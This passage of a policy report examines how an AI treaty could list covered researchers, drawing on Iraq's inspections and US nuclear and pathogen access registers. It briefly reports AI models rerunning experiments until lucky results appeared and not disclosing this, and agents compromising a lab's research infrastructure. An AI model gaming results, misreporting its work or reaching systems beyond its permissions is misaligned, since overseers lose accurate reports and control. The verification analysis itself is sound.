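Kay went back to Iraq after the invasion as head of the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 military and intelligence staff that searched for the weapons. The group had found no active capability to produce weapons of mass destruction, a preliminary result that Kay discussed in an October 2003 interview with the BBC reporter Corbin (2004). He later acknowledged in the Arms Control Association's *Searching for the Truth About Iraq's WMD* that Iraq might not have destroyed every weapon it had before 1991.

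The December list was seriously deficient, even though Iraq had no active weapons programme to hide. The people missing from it had done real weapons work but, as far as anyone has been able to show, only before 1991. Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council in January that he presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none.

### Why the names were missing

If Iraq was not protecting an active programme, it may have left people out because it feared for their safety. Iraq had said in 1991 that collecting names put its scientists' lives at risk, and it had seen information from that inspection reach Washington before it reached the UN. By December 2002 the United States was threatening to invade. The resolution also let inspectors interview scientists abroad and help their families travel, which a suspicious government could easily see as an invitation to defect.

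But Iraq did name 685 people working on current missiles, who would surely have interested an invading army more than retired chemists would. Fear also can't explain why Iraq left out people it had already named to the UN. Many of those who refused private interviews may have been more afraid of their own government. Blix suspected that they wanted a witness to confirm they had said nothing the authorities would dislike.

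Poor records probably explain some of the gaps, since the programmes were old, several of their main sites had been bombed, and Iraq had destroyed many documents. Secrecy within the government may have made the gaps worse. Kay recalled that security forces had hidden uranium enrichment equipment on a military base without telling the base commander. With that much secrecy, it is quite possible that no office ever had a complete staff list. Blix did not accept that the records had vanished, because a government should still have had budgets and accounts. Lost records also do not explain why the list left out people named in Iraq's own earlier declarations. Iraq still had those texts, because the weapons chapters it filed three weeks before the list were largely reworked versions of them. Haste might explain these omissions, if the officials who compiled the list never compared it with the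 earlier declarations.

Iraq may also have left names out deliberately, even if it had no hidden weapons. Its December declaration reproduced an earlier submission but omitted a table showing imports of about 650 kilograms of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Blix thought the omission was deliberate because the pages had been renumbered. Officials willing to omit that table might also have omitted the name of an awkward witness, such as a scientist who remembered making more anthrax than Iraq had declared, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

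Reluctance best fits the timing. Iraq had never genuinely accepted disarmament, in Blix's view, and it tended to give the inspectors what they pressed for and little more. It added 80 names after he complained in person. It supplied the 183 chemical names eight days after the date of the document in which UNMOVIC set out its own figures, 132 and 325, a gap of about 195. Iraq may have found nearly that many people by coincidence, or its officials may have searched properly once they knew what was wrong. But the match is also what one would expect if the government admitted only as much as it thought the inspectors already knew.

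If that is what happened, UNMOVIC weakened its own test by publishing the number. A state that knows how many names the inspectors have can stop at that total, so the inspectors can't learn whether it would have listed more. But keeping the number secret would have been unfair to Iraq, because the Security Council had required UNMOVIC to define Iraq's remaining tasks clearly and precisely, which UNMOVIC understood as a protection against inspectors who kept raising their demands. UNMOVIC could have compromised by telling Iraq that the chemical list was far too short, and perhaps giving a few examples, without revealing how many other names were in the database.

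## Deciding who must be listed

Blix asked Iraq to list its weapons staff from the most senior down, but left Iraq to decide where to stop. An AI agreement could avoid this by defining a covered person precisely enough that a laboratory and an inspector would produce the same list. The definition could depend on a person's employer, the work she does, the systems she can access, her skills or her past jobs. The choice would greatly affect the length of the list, because estimates of the number of people relevant to frontier AI range from fewer than 150 to tens of millions.

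### How many people there are

Most of the estimates come from the notes to MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025. Scher and colleagues started with the published contributor lists for six models, which have 2,708 names in total: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count, and other companies may have the necessary talent, so Scher and colleagues raised their estimate to 5,000 technical staff. Nearly half of that figure is therefore an allowance for people not on the six lists.

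The 2,708 are credits on particular models. An engineer who worked on Gemini 1.5 and then moved to OpenAI could be counted twice, while someone who joined Google a month after the Gemini paper came out would not be counted. The three American lists average about 720 names and the three Chinese lists about 180. The Chinese companies may need only a quarter of the staff, or they may credit fewer of the people who helped. A verification body that didn't know which was true might wrongly suspect a Chinese laboratory of hiding most of its researchers. Even counting the names is difficult. Baker and colleagues found 529 contributors to Llama 3, 30 fewer than Scher and colleagues.

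The lowest estimate comes from David Luan, the head of Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence. He said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the enormous computing budget needed to build a frontier model. This is one manager's opinion about whom to put in charge, and it excludes the hundreds of others who would do most of the work. A government also could not turn it into a rule without asking him for the names.

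About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. This is a rough measure of the wider research community, including students and academics who have never trained a large model, but it leaves out company researchers who don't attend. For chip companies, Scher and colleagues counted 896,000 employees at ten firms and rounded up to a million. Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones, account for more than half of the total. Scher and colleagues think the crucial chip researchers may number only a few thousand. Their highest estimate is that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, such as the 4.8 million who have taken a popular online course in machine learning.

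In June 2026 Scher gave tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter to frontier AI, but he based it on the same 2025 estimates. The newest of the six contributor lists dates from August 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes in detail how much the company's researchers use AI but does not give their number. Negotiators would have to ask the companies for current headcounts, after first specifying whom to count. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

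### Five possible rules

The simplest rule would be to list all technical staff of every covered developer. An employment contract or a payroll entry would usually show whether someone works there, so most disputes would be about what "technical" means and which parts of a company count as the developer. If only Google DeepMind counts, the list might have a few thousand names, but if all of Google does, it would also include engineers who maintain maps and email. The rule would wrongly include the programmer who fixes a chatbot's billing page, and it would miss contractors, consultants and the staff of the company that owns the data centre. A developer could shorten its list by moving a team to a new subsidiary, unless the agreement covered subsidiaries too.

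A function rule would instead cover people by the work they do. The obvious functions are pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data; post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools; work on the infrastructure that keeps thousands of chips working together; and choosing and preparing data. To settle a dispute, inspectors could check project plans and records of who changed which code, and ask colleagues what the person worked on. Job titles would be poor evidence because the employer chooses them.

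These four functions are broad. The research group Epoch AI has published a more detailed taxonomy, which divides frontier AI research into more than sixty tasks across six phases: deciding what to work on, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. An agreement could pick from these tasks but should not adopt whole phases, because "running" includes serving finished models to customers and "communicating" includes status updates. A function rule also misses skilled people who are currently doing other work. Unless it sets a minimum amount of time, it also wrongly includes people for whom covered work is only a small part of their job.

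An access rule would cover anyone who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), change its training code, or start or approve very large computing jobs. Nuclear sites already control access in a similar way. There is better evidence of who meets this rule than any other, because a computer system has to record permissions to enforce them. An engineer whose account could read the weights on 3 March belonged on the list that day, whatever her title. The records are less useful if colleagues share accounts, and the company that keeps them could alter them.

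An access rule would miss some important people, such as a chief scientist who gives instructions but never logs in, or a theorist who works out a better training method on paper. A threshold for large computing jobs would also miss people who test ideas on a small scale. According to an analysis that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. An access rule would also include administrators who back up the weights but know nothing about training. Whether that is a mistake depends on the agreement's purpose, because an administrator could steal a frontier model even without being able to design one. An access rule also gives a company that wants a shorter list a reason to let fewer people reach the weights, which would make the weights harder to steal.

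Listing people by demonstrated skill is attractive because the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare and people keep them after leaving a declared project. But there is no good way to settle disputes over who qualifies. Publications, contributor credits and the opinions of former colleagues are evidence of skill, but a state that wanted to leave someone off the list could probably find an expert to call her work ordinary. The rule would also miss people who learned those skills inside a secretive company and never published, and would wrongly include academics with impressive papers but no experience of large training runs.

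Both MIRI drafts, including the one published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use past work as part of the test for who must be listed. The research was legal when people did it, so someone would have to decide which past jobs count. Old contracts and contributor lists could settle many cases. The contributor lists are also public, so a verification body could start compiling names before it received a state's declaration, then check whether the declaration includes them. A rule based on past work misses newcomers and includes people who spent one summer at a laboratory and have since left the field. It also needs a cut-off date, which resolution 1441 lacked.

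The rules also differ in how well they would work after a halt in training. Employer and function rules are easiest to apply while declared projects are running. Once training stops, skill and past work become the main ways to identify the people who could restart it. Access to weights would still matter, since Scher expects that companies could keep serving existing models under such an agreement, and someone would have to look after the weights.

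### Six hard cases

The table applies each rule to six people whose position is unclear.

| Person | Employer | Function | Access | Skill | Past work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor writing training data | No | Yes, as data work | No | No | Yes, if data work counts |
| Cloud engineer | No | Yes, as infrastructure | Depends on her permissions | Probably not | Yes, if infrastructure counts |
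| Safety researcher with access to weights | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Professor consulting one day a week | Only if consultants count | Yes, unless part-time work is exempt | Only if he has an account | Yes | Yes |
| Chip designer | Only if the developer designs its own chips | No | No | Not in training models | Yes, under the MIRI drafts |
| Founder with no product | Not yet | Not yet | No | Yes, if she has a record | Yes, if she left a frontier developer recently |

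Suppose the contractor is a retired chemist who works from home for an agency, writing example answers to chemistry questions. He may not know which AI model they are for. He shouldn't be on the list, because he could do little to help a secret project and there may be a great many people like him. A function rule should leave him out but include the employee who decides how much chemistry goes into the training data.

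A cloud engineer at the company that rents out the data centre might replace broken chips without knowing what they are computing, or she might have administrator rights that let her read everything on the machines. Both jobs count as infrastructure, so a rule based on job function would treat them alike, while one based on access would list the engineer only if she had administrator rights.

The safety researcher retrains copies of a model to study whether it deceives its users. Her employer could argue that this is testing the product, not developing it, but the techniques are much the same as those used in post-training. She should be listed either way, because she can copy the weights. Inspectors would also want to talk to her, since her job is to notice when something is wrong with the model.

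An exemption for people who spend less than half their time on a project would leave out a professor who works on it one day a week, even though he might come up with a good idea in an afternoon. A minimum number of days per year would work better. The professor would work nearly fifty days a year, more than some newly hired full-time employees would have worked by the baseline declaration.

The revised MIRI draft restricts the design of more powerful or more efficient AI chips, so a designer who did this work before the agreement would be subject to monitoring. Listing these designers could mean searching the staff of companies with almost a million employees. Scher suggests checking the tools instead. Chip designers depend on software from a few firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA), and only a handful of factories can make the most advanced chips. An agreement could monitor those companies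 and leave designers off the personnel list.

The founder is the hardest of the six cases. She might have left a frontier developer last year, raised money and hired six former colleagues, but not trained anything. Under a licensing agreement, the verification body could reasonably wait until she applied for a licence or rented a large number of chips. Under a halt, it should investigate companies like hers straight away, and only the skill and past-work rules would put her on the list.

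### When AI does part of the research

AI systems already do a large share of the work at Anthropic, one of the companies that a list would cover. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks, among other things, how much of the company's research and development its own model, Claude, performs. Claude led about 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

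The figure uses a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involvement. "Led" means level 4, where a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the task. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and a person, and none of the work measured reached level 5. Anthropic used about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. One copy of Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and another assigned the levels. A company's model judging its own contribution is not ideal evidence, but a rise from 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a scoring quirk.

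By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. At the same ratio, a declared project with 500 people would use 1,550 agent-workdays every day. Nobody knows how many extra employees that is equal to, since an agent may do far more or far less than a person in eight hours. Inspectors who estimate a project's size from its staff list could therefore be badly wrong.

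OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents produce is high-level planning. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The best evidence that expert supervision still matters comes from an Epoch AI experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models were each given 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until some scored better by chance, and neither reported this straightforwardly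 in its write-up. A project that relied on these models would need someone able to tell a real advance from a lucky run. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but still did not match the human method.

The evaluator METR reached a similar conclusion after a review inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, according to a summary by Globaia. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

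People who direct AI agents should therefore be on the list if the agents do covered work. Otherwise an engineer could get off the list by having agents write the training code she used to write herself. But using agents should not be enough to put someone on the list. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day, and programmers in banks and hospitals use agents too. The agreement should treat an agent's work as the work of the person directing it, and list that person if the work is covered.

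The list also needs to account for agents' access to systems. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Agents can evidently reach systems that nobody intended them to, so a list based only on the permissions of human accounts could be incomplete even if nobody lied.

If a secret project recruited 500 of the 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, it would take a tenth of them, and their colleagues would notice. If automation cut the number of recruits needed to 30, the project would take only 0.6% of the staff, and their departures would be easy to mistake for ordinary resignations. The project might not need any of the 5,000 if an AI system could supply the expertise. Scher points out that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring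 them intensively raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

Once AI models do the research, lists based on skill and past work would lose most of their value, because they identify people whose knowledge a violator would no longer need. Inspectors would still want to know who controls the chips and the models' weights. A list of 30 such people would be a poor guide to a project's size, but it would show inspectors whom to question. How soon models will reach this point is uncertain, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. The parties should therefore probably review the definition of a covered person every year.

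### A sample clause

A clause in a licensing agreement could combine access and function. It would define a "covered model" as one that a covered project has developed or is developing.

> 1. Each Party shall list every person in its jurisdiction who, at any time in the past twelve months, could:
>    (a) copy the complete weights of a covered model;
>    (b) change the code that trains a covered model; or
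>    (c) start or approve a computing job of more than 10²² operations for a covered project.
> 2. Each Party shall also list every person who, in the same period, spent at least 20 days working for a covered project on pre-training, post-training, training infrastructure or the selection of training data.
> 3. Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply to employees, contractors, consultants and officials. Paragraph 2 does not apply to people who only write or label individual training examples.
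> 4. An AI agent's work and access count as those of the person who directs it.

The figure of 10²² operations is the point at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring training runs. Sixteen H100 chips would reach it in about a week. A person needs to meet only one of the tests to be listed. Requiring both access and function would shorten the list, but it would leave out administrators who can copy the weights and researchers who try out ideas on a few chips.

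This clause covers the safety researcher and the professor but not the contractor. It covers the cloud engineer if her permissions qualify her or if she spends 20 days on the project's training infrastructure. It does not cover the chip designer, so the agreement would need separate rules for chip companies.

The founder stays on the list for up to twelve months after leaving her old employer, then drops off, even if she is quietly assembling a team. That may be acceptable while large projects are legal, because her company will come under the clause when it becomes a covered project. Under a halt it would be a serious gap, because a year after training stopped, the list would consist mostly of people maintaining old models, and almost everyone who knew how to build a new one would have dropped off. A halt would need a past-work rule with a much longer period, perhaps ten years.

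The clause also depends heavily on the developer's own records. Permission logs can show who could copy the weights, but the 20-day test requires someone to record how staff spend their time. A manager who wanted to keep a specialist off the list could give her no access and book her for 19 days.

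## Access registers for nuclear and pathogen workers as a model

Some other fields already routinely list people by what they can access, as the first part of that clause does. The United States keeps *access registers* for nuclear weapons, bomb materials, power reactors and dangerous pathogens. These list the people cleared to reach a sensitive material, site or system. They are meant to keep the wrong people out, but because nobody can start work without an entry, they also show who is able to work there. Inspectors in Iraq had to piece that information together from payrolls and interviews.

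### Four American registers

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. Its manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), sorts jobs by access and technical knowledge. A bomber pilot or a technician who modifies warheads has both and holds a "critical" position. A crane operator who moves the weapons has access but not the knowledge, and holds a "controlled" position. The program does not cover a cook at the same base, who has neither.

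A certifying official interviews each candidate in person. If someone has to start before her background investigation is finished, the official can give her interim certification. The guards' entry list then marks her as interim, and she can't be paired with another interim colleague for work that requires two people.

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers employees and contractors who handle nuclear explosives or the most closely guarded quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It also covers those who know the weak points in shipment security. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* requires managers who want to add other kinds of job to consider first whether tighter controls would make the addition unnecessary. If so, they must use those controls where practicable.

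Each operator of a nuclear power plant decides whom to admit, following the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. The rules apply to anyone who enters the protected part of the site without an escort, and to anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, including remotely. Each plant also keeps a shorter list for its "vital areas". A manager must re-approve this list at least every 31 days and keep on it only people who still need to go in.

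The operators share their results through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS), which was running by 1989, according to Areva's *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing*. PADS members agree to follow a common screening standard, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 03-01* (2014). If a plant learns something worrying about a worker, it must notify every other plant where she has access, and do so the same day. If one plant denies her access, no other plant may let her in, even under escort, until she has completed the full initial screening.

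The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. Anyone who wants access applies to the FBI, which searches government records for anything that legally bars them, such as a serious criminal conviction. The programme then grants or refuses approval.

| | Nuclear weapons (Defense) | Nuclear explosives and bomb material (Energy) | Nuclear power plants | Pathogens |
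|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for entry | A designated job with access | Access to explosives or material, or knowledge of weak points | Unescorted entry, or electronic control | Access to a listed pathogen or toxin |
| Who certifies | Certifying official | The site's senior federal manager, or a delegate | The operator's reviewing official | The programme, after an FBI check |
| What they check | Background, health records, personnel file, drug use; interview | Background, health, psychology, conduct at work, drug and alcohol use | Identity, past jobs, credit, criminal record, references, psychology | Government databases |
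| Renewal | New background investigation every 5 years | Every 12 months | Supervisor's review every year; criminal and credit checks every 3 or 5 years | Every 3 years |
| Removal | Suspension, or decertification if a second official agrees | Supervisor removes at once; manager can revoke | Operator withdraws access | Programme bars people the law excludes; laboratory deletes leavers |
| People covered | No total in the manual | No total in the rules | No total in the rules | 8,902 at the end of 2024 |

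The pathogen figure comes from the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which covers 230 registered organisations. For nuclear power plants, the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counts 21 drug, alcohol and fatigue programmes at 53 facilities, but its count does not give the number of workers.

### One technician, from nomination to removal

Before a technician can assemble nuclear explosives for a contractor at a weapons plant, the Energy Department's programme requires her to hold a high-level security clearance and sign forms that let officials collect and share information about her. Her supervisor reports on her conduct. A doctor examines her against a written analysis of the job, a psychologist tests and interviews her, and a security specialist reads her file. She also takes drug and alcohol tests. A management official weighs the results, and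 the certifying official then decides whether to approve her and must refuse if there is any doubt.

From then on she has at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year, and gets two hours to turn up for each. She can't drink alcohol in the eight hours before a shift. If she is off sick for five days in a row, she has to see the site's medical staff before going back to her normal duties. The whole review happens again every year.

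In her fourth year, her supervisor notices outbursts of anger and skipped safety steps. He takes her off the work immediately and makes sure she can't enter the areas where the material is, even with an escort. He has 24 hours to tell the management official, who has five business days to notify her in writing. The removal alone is not a reason to cut her pay.

If the management official decides that a worker no longer qualifies, he sends a written account of the case to the certifying official. The certifying official can return her to work, keep her off the job while she gets treatment, or recommend that the site's manager revoke her certification. The manager must explain the decision to her and tell her how to seek a review. An under secretary of the department can overturn the decision.

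The worker loses access on the first day, long before anyone has decided whether she is unreliable. A personnel declaration could work the same way. The state would report that someone had lost access to a project without having to report the accusation.

### Evidence on the screening

There is little evidence on how well any of this stops dangerous people. In 2024 the pathogen programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI's check ruled out 18 people, or about one in 235. Seven were in the country illegally, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental-health ruling. Four appealed and lost. The U.S. Code also allows checks for people whom agencies suspect of terrorism or of being foreign agents, but none of the 18 was refused on those grounds.

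A low refusal rate could mean that unsuitable people don't apply, or that the check misses them. The programme also reports that, since it began in 2003, work in its laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no known illness among the public. We can't infer from this good safety record how many attackers, if any, the screening kept out.

In the best-known insider case, the US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The attacks came before the present approval system, but Ivins kept working at the laboratory until 2008, when he died without standing trial. If the department was right, the new system could have identified him at any time in about five years, but a records check can find only what a court or an agency has already recorded.

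The two weapons programmes try to do better by asking colleagues to watch for changes in behaviour. The Defense Department collects annual figures on how many people it certifies and decertifies, but even a complete set would be hard to interpret. A high decertification rate might mean that supervisors are alert or that the initial selection was careless.

For power plants, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives 64 findings from 162 security inspections in 2025, a few of them at fuel plants. Only two findings led to escalated enforcement. The number of findings was 48% lower than in 2024, partly because the NRC had changed how it inspects. These inspections also cover cybersecurity, equipment and guard training, so they reveal little about screening. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed measures for individual workers,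 such as how often they break drug and alcohol rules before and after they gain access, but these violations are much easier to measure than disloyalty.

Reliability screening also gives people a reason to hide problems. The technician must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and the report could take her off the job, so she may avoid seeing a doctor. The programme protects her pay at first, but she still risks losing her certification.

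Cost is another complaint. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026), the NRC proposed looser plant security rules, including less random drug testing for most employees and changes to access authorization. It expects the whole package to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the changes would let owners "dramatically weaken" their defences against terrorists. Neither side has shown how much security the screening itself provides.

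### What an AI agreement could borrow

The registers are a more encouraging model for listing personnel than for screening them, and the list is the part an AI agreement needs. If a laboratory requires a register entry before it opens an account, a new engineer can't start work until somebody has entered her. Nobody has to remember to report her separately, and the laboratory can produce its roster by printing the register.

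The size of a register for frontier AI staff also looks manageable. The pathogen programme tracks almost 9,000 people at 230 organisations, more than the estimated 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies.

AI engineers often work on machines in another city, so a gate with a badge reader would miss many of them. The nuclear plant rule that covers remote electronic control is a better model. The 31-day re-approval of the list would also be worth copying, because without something like it, people who changed teams a year ago would stay on the list and keep their old permissions.

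A register has to count people, not permissions. At the end of 2024, the pathogen programme had 9,225 access approvals but only 8,902 approved people, because some worked at more than one organisation. An AI register could avoid double counting by giving each person one number for life.

When an industry runs its own register, a dispute can cut a company off from it, as happened with PADS. The utility company NextEra left the Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade group in charge of PADS, in 2018, and the institute ended its access to the database. NextEra's subsidiary Florida Power & Light sued, according to Courthouse News' *Nuclear Plant Loses Access to Background Check Database*. It was about to shut down a reactor for maintenance, which can more than double the number of workers at the plant, and said that without the database it would have to screen them from scratch. The institute replied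 that it was still supplying the information that federal rules required. Florida Power & Light also pointed out in its lawsuit that if one operator drops out, the database becomes incomplete for all the others. AI companies have disputes with each other at least as often as utilities do, so their licences should require them to use the register, and a public authority should run it.

### What would not carry over

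All four registers are domestic. The closest to an international version is a US Defense Department requirement that NATO allies whose personnel have access to American nuclear weapons run their own equivalent programmes. No rival government sees any of these lists, though one might see the lists kept under an AI agreement.

Governments and employers also use these registers to judge whether their own workers are trustworthy. The Defense Department looks for "allegiance to the United States", and a certifying official can decertify someone because he has lost confidence in her. This would be dangerous under an AI agreement, because a government that was breaking the agreement would consider an engineer unreliable if she might tell the inspectors. An AI register should therefore record people without assessing their trustworthiness, and the authority should have to enter anyone a developer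 names. That would also make the register cheaper and much less intrusive, since it would not need anyone's medical or credit history. Companies could still vet their staff separately to prevent theft.

The operator of a nuclear plant has its own reasons to keep the register accurate, because it doesn't want a saboteur in the control room. A state with a secret AI project would want to keep that project's staff off the register, and it could keep a perfect register at its declared laboratories while running the project somewhere else.

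Model weights can also be copied, whereas plutonium has to be physically carried out. Even the pathogen programme has trouble keeping material in the right place, and two of the 14 security matters it referred to the FBI in 2024 involved pathogens or toxins found outside registered space or missing from the inventory. A copy of a model on an unregistered cluster would be worse, because people could use and improve it there indefinitely without going through a system that checks their names.

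### A register for weights and training runs

A system for AI could start from the sample clause's three permissions, for weights, training code and large computing jobs. Suppose an engineer joins a licensed developer. The developer checks her passport and enters her in a national register, which gives her a number. Her manager then requests permission for her to change the training code. The access system looks up her number, finds a current entry and opens the account. The account closes if she leaves or if her manager does not renew the permission after 31 days.

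The state could then generate the access part of its declaration, and later change notices, from the register. It would have to add by hand the people the clause covers only because of their work. An AI agent would run under the number of the person directing it and would lose access when that person did.

Such an arrangement would be fairly simple to check in principle. Inspectors would get a list of every account with one of the permissions from each system that stores weights, holds training code or schedules jobs, and look for accounts without a register entry. They could also set up an unregistered test account and try to open the weights with it. If the account could open them, the register would not be controlling access, and the roster would be no more reliable than a list the company wrote itself.

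An access register is most vulnerable to the developer's own administrators, who could create a hidden account, leave it out of the export and delete the record of its use. Nuclear plants that keep electronic access records must already store them so that nobody can alter them once archived. An AI agreement could go further by requiring developers to send a copy of each permission change straight to storage outside their control. Administrators would then have to keep a hidden account out of the records from the moment they created it, which is harder than deleting the account just before an inspection.

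## What each entry contains and who may see it

An access register could supply most of a declaration automatically, but the parties would still have to agree on what each entry contains. Inspectors would need enough detail to distinguish between people who share a common name, such as Wang Wei, but too much detail would help anyone who stole the file identify people worth bribing.

The table shows one complete entry. The engineer, the official and the company are fictional.

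| Field | Example | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement number | 7Q4M-91KD-X2RT | Follow one person through later declarations |
| Legal name, original script | 王维 | Find her in domestic records |
| Legal name, Latin letters | WANG Wei | Find her in papers and contributor lists |
| Employer | Redcliff Group | Count each developer's staff |
| Legal entity | Redcliff Training Systems (Hangzhou) Co., Ltd. | Find the payroll that should include her |
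| Covered project | P-014 | Compare the project's staff with its size |
| Role category | Training infrastructure | Choose whom to interview |
| Access level | Training code and large jobs, not weights | Compare with the permissions on her account |
| Work location | Hangzhou, site 3 | Visit her at work |
| Start and end dates | 14 February 2028, no end date | Check whether she should have been there on a given day |
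| Previous covered post | Pre-training, P-006, Redcliff Research (Beijing), until 31 January 2028 | See whether former colleagues are moving together |
| Certifying official | Chen Jing, national AI register, 1 March 2028 | Know who answers for the entry |

Entries could omit some of these fields. The employer is usually clear from the legal entity. The previous post is essential only in the baseline declaration, because after that the verification body can look up the engineer's number in its own files. The access level could stay at the laboratory, where inspectors can read it from the permission system. It is also the field most useful to a thief, because it shows who can copy the weights.

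Somebody should sign for the entries, though one official could sign the whole file instead of each entry. Scher notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, his model for signed staff statements, sets criminal penalties for executives who certify false accounts. An official facing a similar penalty would have a reason to ask questions before signing.

The entry does not include a home address, salary or family details. Iraq complained in 1991 that inspectors wanted information about employees' families, which an AI agreement does not need.

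### Telling people apart

She, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* that the names 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become "Wang Wei" in pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters. *Which Wei Wang?*, an American Physical Society editorial, lists eight Chinese names that become identical in this way. The surname alone is little help, since about 108 million people in China are called Wang, according to *The Impact of Author Name Ambiguity on Bibliometric Validity*.

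She and colleagues measured the effect in 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals. The papers had 81,177 different author names in characters but only 68,601 in pinyin, about 15% fewer. Some people shared a name even in characters. The researchers used co-authors, employers, citations and subject matter to tell them apart, and estimated that the 81,177 names belonged to 106,411 people.

Name clashes should be rare within a single laboratory. In *Cross-cultural structures of personal name systems reflect general communicative principles*, Ramscar, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 425 scientists from each of six countries and found that almost every full name was unique. When they shortened given names to initials, as many journals do, the average Korean name had about 98 others among 1,000 that were identical or one letter different, compared with 23 for the average Chinese name and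 fewer than one for the average Western name. Entries should therefore give names in full. Clashes will be more common when a checker compares the roster with a much larger list, such as a national payroll database.

The Latin spelling is still necessary because much of the public evidence uses it. Google's report on its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) models lists contributors over many pages, all in Latin letters, including a Wei Wang. An inspector can convert 王维 to "Wang Wei" but can't recover the characters from the Latin spelling. Some contributors also give an English first name in brackets beside a Chinese one, so a field for other names would be useful.

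A passport number would show which of several engineers named Wang Wei a state had declared, but passport numbers change when people renew their passports, and some engineers have no passport. The U.S. government's notification forms for New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, flag inspectors who have new passports and list both the old and new data when an inspector's details change. A passport number would also help a hostile government recognise an engineer at its border.

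Researchers register their own ORCID numbers and keep them when they change jobs or countries. But an engineer who never publishes has little reason to get one. Institutions can verify a researcher's affiliation, which ORCID contrasts with traditional self-reported profiles. The number also leads to a public profile, so using it would not hide anyone's identity.

Each entry should identify the person by a random number issued by the verification body, not the state, so that an engineer who moved from an American developer to a Chinese one would keep the same number. A state that issued its own numbers could give one person two numbers and disguise a transfer to another project as a resignation and an unrelated hire. The body would check each person's passport and date and place of birth once, then store those details separately from the declaration. Inspectors looking for undeclared engineers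 would still need names, because an engineer whom the state had never declared would have no number.

### Who sees the names

The least revealing declaration would contain only headcounts. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already exchange these for laboratories that work on defence against biological weapons. States use the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* to report the number of military and civilian staff at each facility, with separate totals for scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff. They also give a rough number of contractors. They don't name the staff, but they must list recent publications with their authors.

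The returns are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, so some of the information is more than 15 months old when it arrives. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) also describes low participation and doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate. For AI, an inspector could use headcounts to judge whether a laboratory had a plausible number of staff for its projects, but could not tell from them whether a particular engineer had been counted.

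A state could instead keep the names secret and give the verification body a code that commits the state to them. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes such a scheme for North Korea, which might refuse to give the United States a full list of its weapons sites while talks could still collapse. The scheme uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from a piece of text. Changing one letter of the text changes the hash.

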